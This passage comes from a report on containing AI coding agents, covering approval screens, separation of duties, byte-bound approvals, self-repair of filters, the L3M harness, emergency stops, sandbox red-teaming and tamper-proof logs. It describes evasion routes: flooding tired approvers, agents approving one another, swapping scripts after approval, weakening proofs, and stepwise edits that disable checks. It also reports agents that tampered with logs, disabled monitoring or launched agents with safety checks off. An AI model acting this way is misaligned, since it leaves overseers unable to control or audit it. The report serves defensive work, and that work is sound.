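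Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organising them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the best screen reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range was from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. It didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either one. Unsafe requests are also much rarer in ordinary work than in this experiment, which probably makes people less alert to them.

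Software can handle some of these cases without a person. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let the monitor behind their screen block actions itself. With one of the two agents they tested, the number of attacked runs in which unsafe actions went ahead fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. They suggest asking a person when the monitor lacks the evidence to decide, and telling that person what is missing.

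Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, such as reading secrets and running destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but it gives some support to showing approvers exactly how a new policy differs from the old one.

### Twelve decisions a day

Suppose a company's agents make 200 policy updates a day and 6% of them widen permissions, the share Shi and colleagues found in Progent's tests. A person then has to decide

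200 × 0.06 = 12 requests a day

At the best screen's median time of 33.2 seconds per request, an approver could review the 12 requests in under 7 minutes. Reviewing all 200 updates would take about 1 hour 51 minutes, and the approver would probably stop reading closely long before the end.

A light load doesn't make the approver reliable. If one unsafe request arrives each month and the approver accepts such requests 24.2% of the time, the chance of accepting at least one in a year is

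1 − (1 − 0.242)¹² ≈ 96%

This calculation assumes the twelve decisions are independent. Even if the true figure is much lower, the owner should choose a ceiling low enough that one wrong approval is survivable.

A compromised agent can also send more requests on purpose, so that a tired approver eventually says yes. Kodathala and colleagues built a system that limits how often an agent may ask, merges duplicate requests and locks out an agent after repeated refusals. Flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. Real people may behave differently, but a jump from 12 requests a day to 60 should prompt the owner to investigate the agent.

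Some products reduce the number of approval requests by turning repeated approvals into a standing rule. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If a developer has allowed registry access on ten mornings, the supervisor could offer to prepare a standing rule for the developer to review, but it shouldn't create one automatically.

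### When agents approve one another

Separation of duties means that whoever proposes a sensitive action is not allowed to approve it. Accounting departments have long used this rule. If one employee enters a payment and another releases it, a thief has to corrupt or deceive both.

The benefit depends on how often the second approver catches what the first one misses:

P(both approve) = P(A approves) × P(B approves, given that A approved)

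Anthropic's trial provides a rough test because the testers and the automatic reviewer judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The reviewer let 116 (11.0%) through. The testers approved 110 of those, so requiring both to agree would have lowered the failure rate only to 10.4%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. Adding a hurried user to the automatic reviewer would therefore have helped very little here, though a specialist with a better screen might catch more.

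Two agents may be even less independent. Jing cites an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. For example, the build agent could start a subagent and ask it to approve registry access. The company's records would show two parties, even though the build agent had both made the request and written the approver's instructions.

A similar problem arises when the agents share a model, an account or a source of information, because one successful attack can affect both. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week security test. Two agents rightly distrusted an email supposedly from their owner. They then asked whoever was using the owner's chat account to confirm that they were the owner, although the attacker might have controlled that account too.

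An approving agent needs its own credentials and its own access to the supervisor's records. The requesting agent must not be able to choose, create or instruct it. Using a different model makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. For requests that could do serious harm, at least one approver should be a person with time to investigate. Jing's experiments exclude collusion, so they don't show how well these measures work against agents that cooperate.

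### Tying an approval to one action

An approver can make the right decision and still authorise the wrong action if the agent can change what runs afterwards. European rules address a similar problem in remote payments by requiring the approval code to be tied to the amount and the recipient, so changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same principle to agents.

Suppose the developer approves a script that installs the missing package. The supervisor computes a hash of the script's exact bytes and stores it with the approval. The monitor runs the script only if

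hash(bytes about to run) = hash(bytes approved), the approval is unused, and its expiry time hasn't passed

Leaving out any part of this check creates a gap:

- *Exact bytes.* If the approval names only a file or a purpose, the agent can show the approver a harmless script and later put something else in the file. Approving the command that starts a script isn't enough either. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, such a command can look routine while the script contains arbitrary code. The hash has to cover both.
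- *A second check at execution.* If the system checks the bytes only when the approver decides, the agent can change them before they run. Adding the later check raised the share of such attacks that Jing's system blocked from 61% to 90%.
- *Single use.* An agent that can reuse an approval can repeat the action when its effect has changed. For example, the same publishing script could send out a different version of the code the next day. Jing's system blocked 78% of attempts to reuse an approval before this rule and all of them afterwards. The component that runs the action should record that the approval has been used, so that a failure elsewhere can't leave it valid.
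- *Expiry.* An unused approval can outlast the circumstances that justified it. By the time the agent uses it, the agent may have read private data or hostile text that it hadn't seen when the approver agreed.

Existing software often does not meet these conditions. Kodathala and colleagues found that what runs could change after approval in four of the eight agent frameworks where they could measure this.

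The approver can't inspect the bytes of every download in a 30-minute session in advance, so the approval should cover the exact bytes of the policy change and work only once, to apply that change. Kodathala and colleagues let an approver leave some details open within a fixed limit, number of uses and duration. For instance, the developer could allow up to five downloads from the list of 400 packages without choosing each one.

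### Two requests for the registry

The build agent could request the same access but give the developer almost no information to judge it by, or the supervisor could present the request with the facts the developer needs to decide.

| | Bad request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The agent | The supervisor, except for the agent's reason |
| User's instructions | Missing | "Repair the failed build. Don't send our code to anyone." |
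| Change | "Network access" | Adds downloads of listed packages from the registry. Uploads stay blocked. |
| Consequence | Missing | Outside code will run in the sandbox. The agent has read private code, and the registry will see which packages it requests. |
| Evidence | Missing | The build server's record of the missing package, with its name and version |
| Agent's reason | "Routine step needed to finish the build." | The same sentence, marked as unverified |
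| Duration | Until someone removes the permission | 30 minutes or five downloads, whichever comes first |
| Reversibility | Missing | The owner can delete the sandbox, but can't recall information that has already left it. |
| Choices | Allow, or always allow | Allow this change, refuse it, or refuse all registry access for this task |
| If nobody answers | The request stays open | It counts as refused after ten minutes |

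The two ways of refusing follow Salerno and colleagues' advice to distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. A developer who doesn't want the agent to use the registry at all can say so once, and the supervisor can then reject rephrased versions of the same request.

Even with the good request, the package may still be unsafe, because an attacker may have added it to the project's requirements. The developer has to check where that requirement came from and who publishes the package, or rely on the colleague who put the package on the approved list.

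## Letting an agent repair the code of its own controls

The build agent has found a real bug in its network filter. Repairing it would change the code that applies the policy. That is harder to check than a change to the policy itself, such as adding the registry to the filter's list, because a program can compare the new policy with the old one.

Suppose the filter allows a request if the destination matches an entry on an allow list and no entry on a short block list of upload servers. The same function checks both lists, and it treats any host name that ends with an entry as a match. The entry *registry.example* therefore also matches *fakeregistry.example*, which anyone could register.

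### Four answers to the agent

| The owner's answer | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid any involvement | Nothing the agent writes can influence the filter | The hole stays open until someone else finds it |
| Accept a report | The owner learns about the hole, and the agent changes nothing | The report may be wrong, or may push the owner towards a harmful change |
| Accept a proposed patch | A repair may be ready within an hour | The patch may contain a mistake or a deliberate flaw that the reviewer misses |
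| Let the agent deploy its patch | The hole closes at once, even at night | The agent controls its own filter, and one bad patch can remove every limit the filter enforces |

Forbidding an agent any involvement in repairing its own controls adds very little protection. A compromised agent can exploit a vulnerability whether or not it is allowed to report it, so the ban mainly stops reports from agents that would have helped. Accepting reports has little downside as long as the owner treats them as untrusted and reproduces each bug before acting on it.

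A proposed patch saves time, and its risk depends on who checks it. The owner can reduce the risk by giving the report to another agent that doesn't work behind the filter. That agent has less to gain from a weak repair, though it may make the same mistakes if it uses the same model.

Letting the agent deploy the patch breaks Anderson's rule that a monitor must be tamper-proof. Researchers who build agents that improve their own harnesses tend to rule it out too. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) concludes that a self-improving harness must never control its own permission boundaries, grading or audit logs. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose protected core rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the core's files. The system also holds a self-modification for review if the measured gain is suspiciously large.

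A series of small edits can do as much damage as one large one. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval step for that tool. This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, showed that an attacker who controls only the practice tasks can sometimes get a self-modifying agent to write lasting insecure behavior into its later versions.

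The best answer is therefore to accept reports and proposed patches, and to leave deployment to someone else.

### Why code is harder to judge than policy

The obvious repair is to make the matching function require an exact match. But suppose the owner built the allow list by copying the registry's published list of servers, which includes *eu-uploads.registry.example*, and the block list contains only *uploads.registry.example*.

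| Destination | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| *registry.example* | Allowed | Allowed |
| *fakeregistry.example* | Allowed | Blocked |
| *eu-uploads.registry.example* | Blocked | Allowed |

The old function blocked the European upload server because the server's name ends with the entry on the block list. The new function looks for an exact match and finds one only on the allow list, so it permits the connection. The patch fixes the reported bug, but the agent could now send private code to that server. A reviewer who tested only the reported bug would miss this, because the new function gives the right result for both the real registry and the fake one.

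The filter allows this set of destinations:

A = {h : h matches the allow list, and h does not match the block list}

A patch that only makes a function's matching stricter can still widen the boundary, because stricter matching shrinks the set through the first condition but can enlarge it through the second.

A solver can find such a case when the old and new policies are both sets of rules, but no program can do the same for all code. For any program Q, someone can write a new filter that behaves like the old one with one exception. On its nth request, the new filter runs Q for n steps and allows one extra address if Q finishes. It therefore permits more than the old filter exactly when Q eventually finishes. A checker that was always right about filters could determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended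 this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

Engineers can still check a particular patch. If the filter is small and its language has no open-ended loops, a solver can often compare the old and new versions much as it compares policies. Owners therefore have good reason to keep enforcement code short and put as much as possible into rules. For larger programs they have to rely mostly on tests and review, and tests can't cover every host name of up to 253 characters.

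### A repair procedure

The owner could handle the build agent's discovery like this:

1. *Private report.* The agent describes the bug to the filter's maintainers through a channel that other agents can't read, because a description of the hole also explains how to use it. The maintainers reproduce the bug on a copy. If it is serious, they cut off the affected agents' network access until they have a repair.
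2. *Isolated patch.* The agent, or another one, edits a separate copy of the source code. No working filter loads anything from that copy, and the patch may not change the policy, the build scripts or the maintainers' tests.
3. *Independent build and tests.* A machine that the agent can't write to builds the new filter and runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. It also sends recorded requests and invented host names through both versions and lists every difference in their decisions.
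4. *Independent review.* Someone whose work the filter doesn't restrict reads the patch and the list of differences. Another agent behind the same filter is a poor reviewer, because it would gain from the same hole.
5. *Staged release.* The operator installs the exact version that the reviewer approved, first for a few agents with little access and then for the rest.
6. *Rollback.* The operator keeps the old version and can restore it without the agent's help.

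During the staged release, the operator can run both filters and allow a request only if both accept it:

A_old ∩ A_new ⊆ A_old

Together, the two filters can't allow a destination that the old one blocks, however badly the new one is written. In the example, the new filter blocks the fake registry and the old one still blocks the European upload server. The new filter has to run in its own sandbox and return only yes or no, because malicious code in it could otherwise attack the machine that enforces the limits. Using both filters can't fix a bug that makes the old one block too much.

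Rolling back a security repair restores the original vulnerability, so the operator may have to block the affected traffic as well. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that a rollback reverses only the effects the recovery system covers.

### An agent that repairs itself under review

An agent called Hope has worked under a similar procedure since February 2026. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes Hope's harness, which lets the agent rewrite its own tools, prompts and core code. Each proposed change goes through automatic checks and then review by a panel of language models. The harness fingerprints the change before and after the review, and abandons it if the two fingerprints differ. The owner chooses whether the agent may edit nothing, only ordinary files, or protected files too.

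In 161 days Hope made 1,085 changes to itself. The reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of its attempts, so the review isn't a formality, but nobody has counted how many bad changes passed. Razzhigaev and colleagues studied only one continuous line of versions, and they acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots.

Some reviews of Hope's code were failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model. The agent found the cause and rewrote the part of the harness that selects what the reviewer reads. The repair was useful, and other models reviewed it, but a compromised agent could make the same kind of change to keep a suspicious file out of later reviews. An owner should therefore treat the code that prepares evidence for reviewers as part of the trusted computing base.

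The controls may also get worse overall even if each change passes review. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes updates, but a separate program decides which to keep. It accepts an update only if the update improves results on the target problem without worsening them on a set of protected cases, and it re-tests the updates together as they accumulate.

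### How good AI-written patches are

AI systems can write security patches quickly and cheaply. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes a competition in which seven teams' automated systems searched real open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43 of the 54. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each competition task cost about $152.

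However, many patches that look correct are wrong. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, tested two simpler agents on the same flaws. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others introduced new bugs. Among the competitors, 83.8% of the winner's patches were correct, but less than a third were correct for two other teams.

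Newer models have the same problem. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, choosing flaws whose cause lay some distance from the crash. To keep agents from just recalling the original patch, they moved the flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code. They then tested each agent's patches with many variants of the input that caused the crash, and with harmless inputs that should still work.

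| Agent | Stopped the reported crash | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |

About four in ten of the Codex patches that stopped the crash were therefore wrong. Half of those failures came from checks that were too narrow, blocking the reported input but letting related inputs reach the flaw. Less often, a check was too broad and rejected valid input. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share that Codex solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%. A manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every test still left part of the cause in place.

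Le, Shi and Xing (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that a patch that stops the known symptom but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw.

A company can still use such patches if people review them, as Google does with those from its CodeMender agent. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reported that the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that human researchers had reviewed every patch first. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes a newer service that attaches CodeMender's patches to Google's automatic bug reports. The service tests each patch in isolation, and Google's engineers review the patches while it is in beta. In the commercial version, the customer's developers approve and apply the patches,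 according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*.

None of this evidence comes from an agent repairing its own controls. The agents worked on other people's software and gained nothing from a weak repair. PatchBench also used flaws that make a program crash, and a tool can detect a crash automatically. A filter that allows the wrong address keeps running normally, so finding the flaw requires knowing which addresses the filter should block.

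More relevant evidence comes from software built around language models. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that on average 72.3% of agents' patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. The agents often blocked particular words or formats in a model's output but left other ways to exploit the same flaw. A filter patched this way would block the reported host name but not its variants.

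Most of these errors were accidental, but *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) cites two studies in which attackers steered coding agents into writing insecure patches that passed functional tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that neither tests nor model reviewers had caught the security failures it confirmed, though it used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model from 2024. These results support using AI to draft a repair to a control, but not letting the draft take effect just because it passed its tests.

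### L3M: new tools without new authority

When an agent changes its harness, the purpose is often to add a tool rather than to repair a control. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness from Amazon that lets an agent write its own tools but gives those tools no authority that the agent doesn't already have.

L3M uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A person writes a grant, which might name the folders an agent can use and the hosts it can contact. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each authority in the grant. Every operation on files, the network or other protected resources requires the matching token, so a tool without a network token cannot even express a network request.

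Suppose the build agent keeps searching through logs for the names of missing packages, and writes a program to do it. Before offering the program as a tool, L3M makes three checks:

- *Form.* The program must be a single expression built from approved parts. It can't create tokens or call the operating system directly. L3M checks the expression's shape before Lean processes it, because processing Lean code can itself run code.
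- *Declared effects.* The program must list the kinds of effect it uses. If it tries to contact a server without declaring network access, it doesn't compile.
- *Authority.* The agent's tokens must cover everything the program declares.

The log tool declares only file reading, so it can't send the logs anywhere, even if a hidden instruction influenced the agent while it wrote the tool.

These checks avoid having to predict what arbitrary code will do. L3M limits which operations a program can name and refuses any program that isn't in the approved form, including many harmless ones.

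An agent can start subagents and give them grants, but it can't issue a grant to itself. If it requests more authority for a subagent than it has itself, L3M refuses the request. The agent also lends each subagent part of its own budget of model calls, so creating subagents doesn't increase the total budget.

### What L3M's proofs assume

Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of the checks in L3M's own code. If a change breaks a proved property, the code doesn't build. If the filter's maintainers had used this method to prove that no address ending with an entry on the block list can pass, the exact-match patch would have failed to build.

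The protection disappears if the agent can also edit the theorem. The agent could weaken the theorem until its patch built, and the proof checker would accept the result because the weaker theorem is true. Eisenach and colleagues therefore say that someone other than the agent must hold the specification and evaluation criteria, and must use them to judge each candidate patch, including any new assumptions in its proofs.

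| Guarantee | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|
| A program the agent writes uses only approved parts | The proof covers the parts the program names directly, and trusts Lean's processing of the source and the code that carries out each operation |
| L3M creates no token without a matching grant | Checks during the build, not a proof, prevent forged tokens |
| A subagent's grant never exceeds its parent's when it starts | A person can later give the subagent more |
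| Irreversible actions that no token limits always get a review | The owner keeps the default review setting |
| The agent can restore a file it edited | Git, the version-control system that stores the old copy, returns the same bytes |

L3M also relies on the Linux kernel, the Lean compiler and several other programs. No theorem covers a whole session, and nothing proves that malicious Lean code can't affect the computer while L3M loads it. The proofs don't cover an agent with an unrestricted shell. They also don't show that an action is wise, so a hijacked agent can still misuse everything in its grant.

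### Review only where undo fails

L3M lets an agent take an action without review if the harness can undo it or a token limits its reach. The agent can edit files because L3M saves the old contents first. It can also upload code to an approved server, even though nobody can undo the upload, because a person chose the server in advance. Eisenach and colleagues call both kinds of action *tame*. A shell command meets neither condition, so it needs review.

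A second model reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, then judges whether the call is safe. It may also suggest a safer alternative, such as L3M's own search tool instead of a shell command. The agent can defend the call, withdraw it or accept the alternative. If the two models still disagree after another round, a person decides. In an unattended session, L3M refuses the call by default.

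Eisenach and colleagues measured how much these limits hindered an agent on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line jobs. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks bypassed | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with a shell and review, disagreements approved | 40.5% |
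| L3M with a shell and review, disagreements refused | 43.2% |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% |
| L3M with tame tools only and no agent-written programs | 24.3% |

Tame tools alone solved about two-thirds as many tasks as L3M with a shell, but fewer than half as many as Claude Code. Part of this second gap probably comes from L3M's untuned prompts, since L3M solved fewer tasks than Claude Code even with a shell and no review. The agent-written programs made a difference of only one task in 37, so the experiment provides little evidence about their value.

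Review didn't clearly change the success rate, but it increased the number of model calls by about 85%. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle, so people would be interrupted far less often. The experiment didn't include attacks, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer would approve a harmful command.

### Emergency stops that the agent can't lift

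Suppose that at two in the morning the build agent finds signs that someone is using the filter's bug to steal code. More code could be stolen before a reviewer responds, which is the best argument for letting the agent deploy its own patch. The owner can instead let the agent trigger a stop that only someone else can lift. The agent signals the supervisor, which cuts off the network, and the operator restores access after repairing the filter.

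This gives the agent no new access, and a stop is much easier to check than a patch. It also allows time for the repair procedure. If a patch takes about 45 minutes to write, as in DARPA's competition, and a reviewer needs another hour, network access is off for a couple of hours.

The supervisor has to carry out the stop and keep it in force. Hope's harness does this when its operator triggers a stop. The supervisor reads the command before the agent can handle it and ends all the agent's processes. A stop that the agent triggers could work the same way, with the operator's separate channel as the only means of lifting it.

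False alarms are the main cost in ordinary use. If a company runs 100 sessions a day and agents wrongly trigger a stop in 0.5% of them, it will have

100 × 0.005 × 365 ≈ 183 false alarms a year

With one real attack a year, more than 99% of the stops would be false alarms. Operators would probably start lifting them without investigating, much as users approve permission prompts. As with approval requests, the supervisor should attach its own record of what happened before the stop.

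An attacker can also cause a stop on purpose by hiding an instruction in an error message. Every agent that reads it could conclude that an attack is under way, and together they could stop all the company's builds. The owner can limit this by letting an agent stop only its own session. A wider stop could require evidence from an independent monitor or approval from a person on call. No stop should switch off the audit log, the monitors or the security team's access, because an attacker could then trigger a stop to hide.

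Stopping can also be unsafe. For an agent that runs a payment service, the owner could prepare a reduced mode that keeps payments running but blocks configuration changes and data exports. The agent could switch to this mode by itself, but only the operator could switch back.

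## Testing the boundary and responding when it fails

The build agent's boundary now includes a proxy outside its virtual machine, a ceiling on its permissions, an approval step and a stop that only the operator can lift. So far this is only a design, and the owner still has to test it, ideally before an attacker hijacks the agent, and decide how to respond when it fails.

### Deciding what counts as failure

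Nobody can test whether an agent is "secure" until somebody says what would prove that it isn't. For the build agent, the owner could write down four things that must never happen:

- Private code reaches any destination except the agent's own branch.
- The agent changes the proxy's rules, the package list or the end of its session.
- Something the agent wrote runs with more privilege than the agent has, before anyone reviews it.
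- A request leaves the virtual machine without leaving a record.

A tester can observe each of these from outside, for example by planting a marked fake secret in the repository and watching the network for it. The tester needs to check effects as well as the monitor's verdicts, because an action can still happen after the monitor refuses it. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, therefore compared a set of decoy files before and after each test command. Of 65 commands, 25 had effects they shouldn't have had when the program running them didn't consult the policy gate, and none did when it consulted the gate. The gate blocked no harmless commands.

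The owner should also decide what results to expect before running the tests. Otherwise, they may be tempted to conclude that a surprising result is how the boundary was supposed to work.

### Putting the tester in the agent's place

If the agent is the adversary, the tester shouldn't have to trick a model first. The owner can give the tester a shell inside the sandbox, the agent's credentials and the boundary's source code. When tests go through a well-behaved model, the model's refusals can be mistaken for the boundary working. In one of Jing's experiments, the agent itself refused 5 of 94 attack commands, so those 5 didn't test the sandbox.

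| What the tester tries | What the owner learns |
|---|---|
| A forbidden action, openly | Whether anything enforces the rule |
| The same action in another form | Whether the rule covers the effect or only one way of writing it |
| A change after approval | Whether the action that runs is the one the approver accepted |
| A file left for another program | Whether a more privileged program acts on it |
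| A message through a shared service | Whether separate agents are really separate |
| Many requests at once | Whether the checks and the log keep up |
| A broken component | Whether failure leads to denial |
| Ordinary work | How much legitimate work the boundary blocks |

The last row matters because a boundary that refuses everything would pass most of the other tests.

### Jing's 313 cases

Jing's September 2026 study followed most of this approach. The system under test puts four roles between an agent and the operating system. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor reviews the records later. Jing assumed that the agent was the attacker and could write any command, but couldn't modify the gate, the policy or the log.

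The 313 cases consist of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised versions of such operations, 31 attempts to misuse an approval and 32 deliberate faults. Jing froze the set of cases before testing any version of the system, then compared eight variants, ranging from one that runs every command directly to the full deployed configuration. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, so the attack success rates for the main variants cover the other 117.

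| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Ordinary tasks denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, with a check of the file just before it runs | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox (deployed) | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

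Adding the sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the earlier defenses had let through, because it limits a command's effects however the command is written. The file check made no difference to these attacks because it guards against a different attack, in which the agent changes a script after approval.

The deployed system blocked 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because the two components had different lists of folders the agent could write to. An owner could probably get some of these tasks to run by making the lists match, without weakening security.

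The percentages are rough because there are so few cases. The 95% confidence interval is 4.1% to 14.0% for the 7.7% figure and 5.2% to 22.2% for the 11.1% figure.

### What the prompt-only baseline measures

Jing also tested a simpler alternative, a prompt that tells a model to get explicit approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each judged 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. One model treated the words "please execute this" as sufficient authorisation.

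These figures overstate how recklessly the models behaved. Jing assumed that an agent working alone would approve its own requests, and so counted a request for approval as permission. A model that stopped to ask, as instructed, therefore failed. Jing's follow-up separates asking for approval from running the command at once. Each of three models usually failed to refuse in 81.8% to 98.0% of the cases it should have refused, but usually chose to run the command at once in only 4.0% to 52.5% of them.

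Jing scored the gate and the models by the same rule, so the scoring didn't favour the gate, although the models were tested on a smaller sample of cases. The baseline is good evidence that a prompt can't replace enforcement, but much weaker evidence about a model whose questions go to an attentive person through a channel the agent can't write to.

### The real sandbox and the simulated one

The 7.7% comes from a simulation that predicted what the sandbox would do in each case. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 had an effect (7.6%).

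The two rates nearly match only by coincidence. The simulation predicted that five of the 94 commands would succeed, but five different commands actually did. Three of those deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and leftover files made a fourth hard to interpret. The fifth was a real escape, possible because the sandbox blocked writes outside the workspace on every drive but blocked deletions only on the drive that held the workspace. The simulation was built on the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writes also blocks deletions.

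A cleaner experiment ran 88 of the commands twice, once with the real sandbox on and once with it off. Turning the sandbox off let through 45 commands that it had refused, and no command got through only when it was on. So the sandbox adds substantial protection, even though the simulation was wrong about which attacks it stops.

Testing on a live system can damage it. During the runs without the sandbox, two commands reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A check Jing had set up for this purpose detected the change, and Jing restored the file. The build agent's owner should therefore test an exact copy of the deployed system, with the same versions and settings but no route to production.

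### Four defects that design review missed

Jing's tests uncovered four defects in the system:

- A programming error made two kinds of request fail every time. The system turned the error into a refusal, so it looked stricter when part of it was simply dead.
- The log lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once.
- The system checked the description of an approved action but not the file that would run. In an end-to-end test, two of seven attacks of this kind deleted a decoy file. After the repair, none of the seven ran.
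- An approval still worked after the agent had used it.

Design review had found none of the defects. But Jing worked alone, and an outside reviewer might have done better than someone checking their own design. Two of the defects didn't show up in the overall success rates, a finding that seems more general. Only tests that ran something exposed them, such as one that resubmitted a used approval.

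The study covers one computer, one version of Windows and one command shell. It used a fixed list of attacks, so no attacker adapted to the system's responses. Jing left out agents that work together, software supply-chain attacks and timing leaks. He also didn't measure how often a person would give in when the agent asked for wider access. The longest runs lasted about a day, which is too short to show whether owners loosen the policy over months of use.

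### Breaking parts on purpose

A boundary fails closed if it denies requests when one of its parts stops working. Jing tested a system with 32 deliberate faults, including a missing or damaged policy, a log the system couldn't write to, and requests it couldn't read. The system failed closed in 87.5% of cases.

For the build agent, the operator could stop the proxy during a download, replace the policy with an unreadable file, fill the disk that holds the log, and disconnect the approver. In each case, someone should watch the network from outside the virtual machine to confirm that nothing gets through. They should also watch the restart, because a monitor that can't find its policy may start with a permissive default.

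If the system fails closed, an agent that can crash its monitor can stop its own work, and perhaps other people's. A payment service would therefore need its reduced mode here too.

A fault test can also stop working without anyone noticing. After a change to Jing's code, one of the deliberate faults no longer broke anything, and the measured rate fell to 81.2% although the system was no worse. Some of the attacks likewise never reached the agent, and one failed because a setting was missing, which looked much like a successful block. Each attack test therefore needs a harmless version that takes the same route and should succeed.

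The owner can also check how well the tests detect defects. In the follow-up, Jing made 50 altered versions of the gate, each with one deliberate defect, and the tests caught 46. Three of the four misses exposed gaps in the test cases. Whether the tests caught the fourth depended on which files were on the test machine. For the build agent, the owner can do a simple version of this by deleting one rule at a time from the proxy's policy and checking that at least one test fails. If none fails, the tests would also miss an accidental deletion of that rule.

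### Attackers that adapt

Even a perfect score on a fixed set of tests leaves room for doubt. If n independent attacks all fail, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Even if 300 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. That estimate applies only to attacks like those tested, and a real attacker will look for a different kind.

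OpenAI uses its own models to look for such attacks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four kinds of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous activity, and monitoring. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary around the whole cluster, because it doesn't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The article also reports that teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to reach the internet or break through one of these layers.

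The tests have found real holes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings are good evidence that the tests are demanding, but weaker evidence that the repaired boundary is sound, because there may be holes the tests didn't find.

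Old incidents make useful tests too. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions, but with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was starting another agent with its safety checks switched off, although the task didn't need that.

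When OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work, the isolation rules change so that it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI then has to depend more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Most companies that use agents also give them this kind of access, so containment tests alone aren't enough for them.

### Records that survive the agent

When a boundary fails, the owner relies on the log to work out what happened. Abdollahi and colleagues mention audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs to hide their actions. Airlock's outside ledger guards against this. The build agent's proxy can get similar protection by sending each record to a separate machine, where the proxy can add entries but not change them.

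A log can lose entries without any attacker. In Jing's measurements, 9.66% of records disappeared when two programs wrote at the same time, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. If an attack leaves ten records and each has an independent 31.32% chance of vanishing, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − (1 − 0.3132)¹⁰ ≈ 98%

The main benchmark had shown a complete log because it ran one case at a time. Jing stopped records from disappearing by making programs take turns writing and wait until each record was on disk. With this fix, no records were lost with up to eight programs writing at once, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

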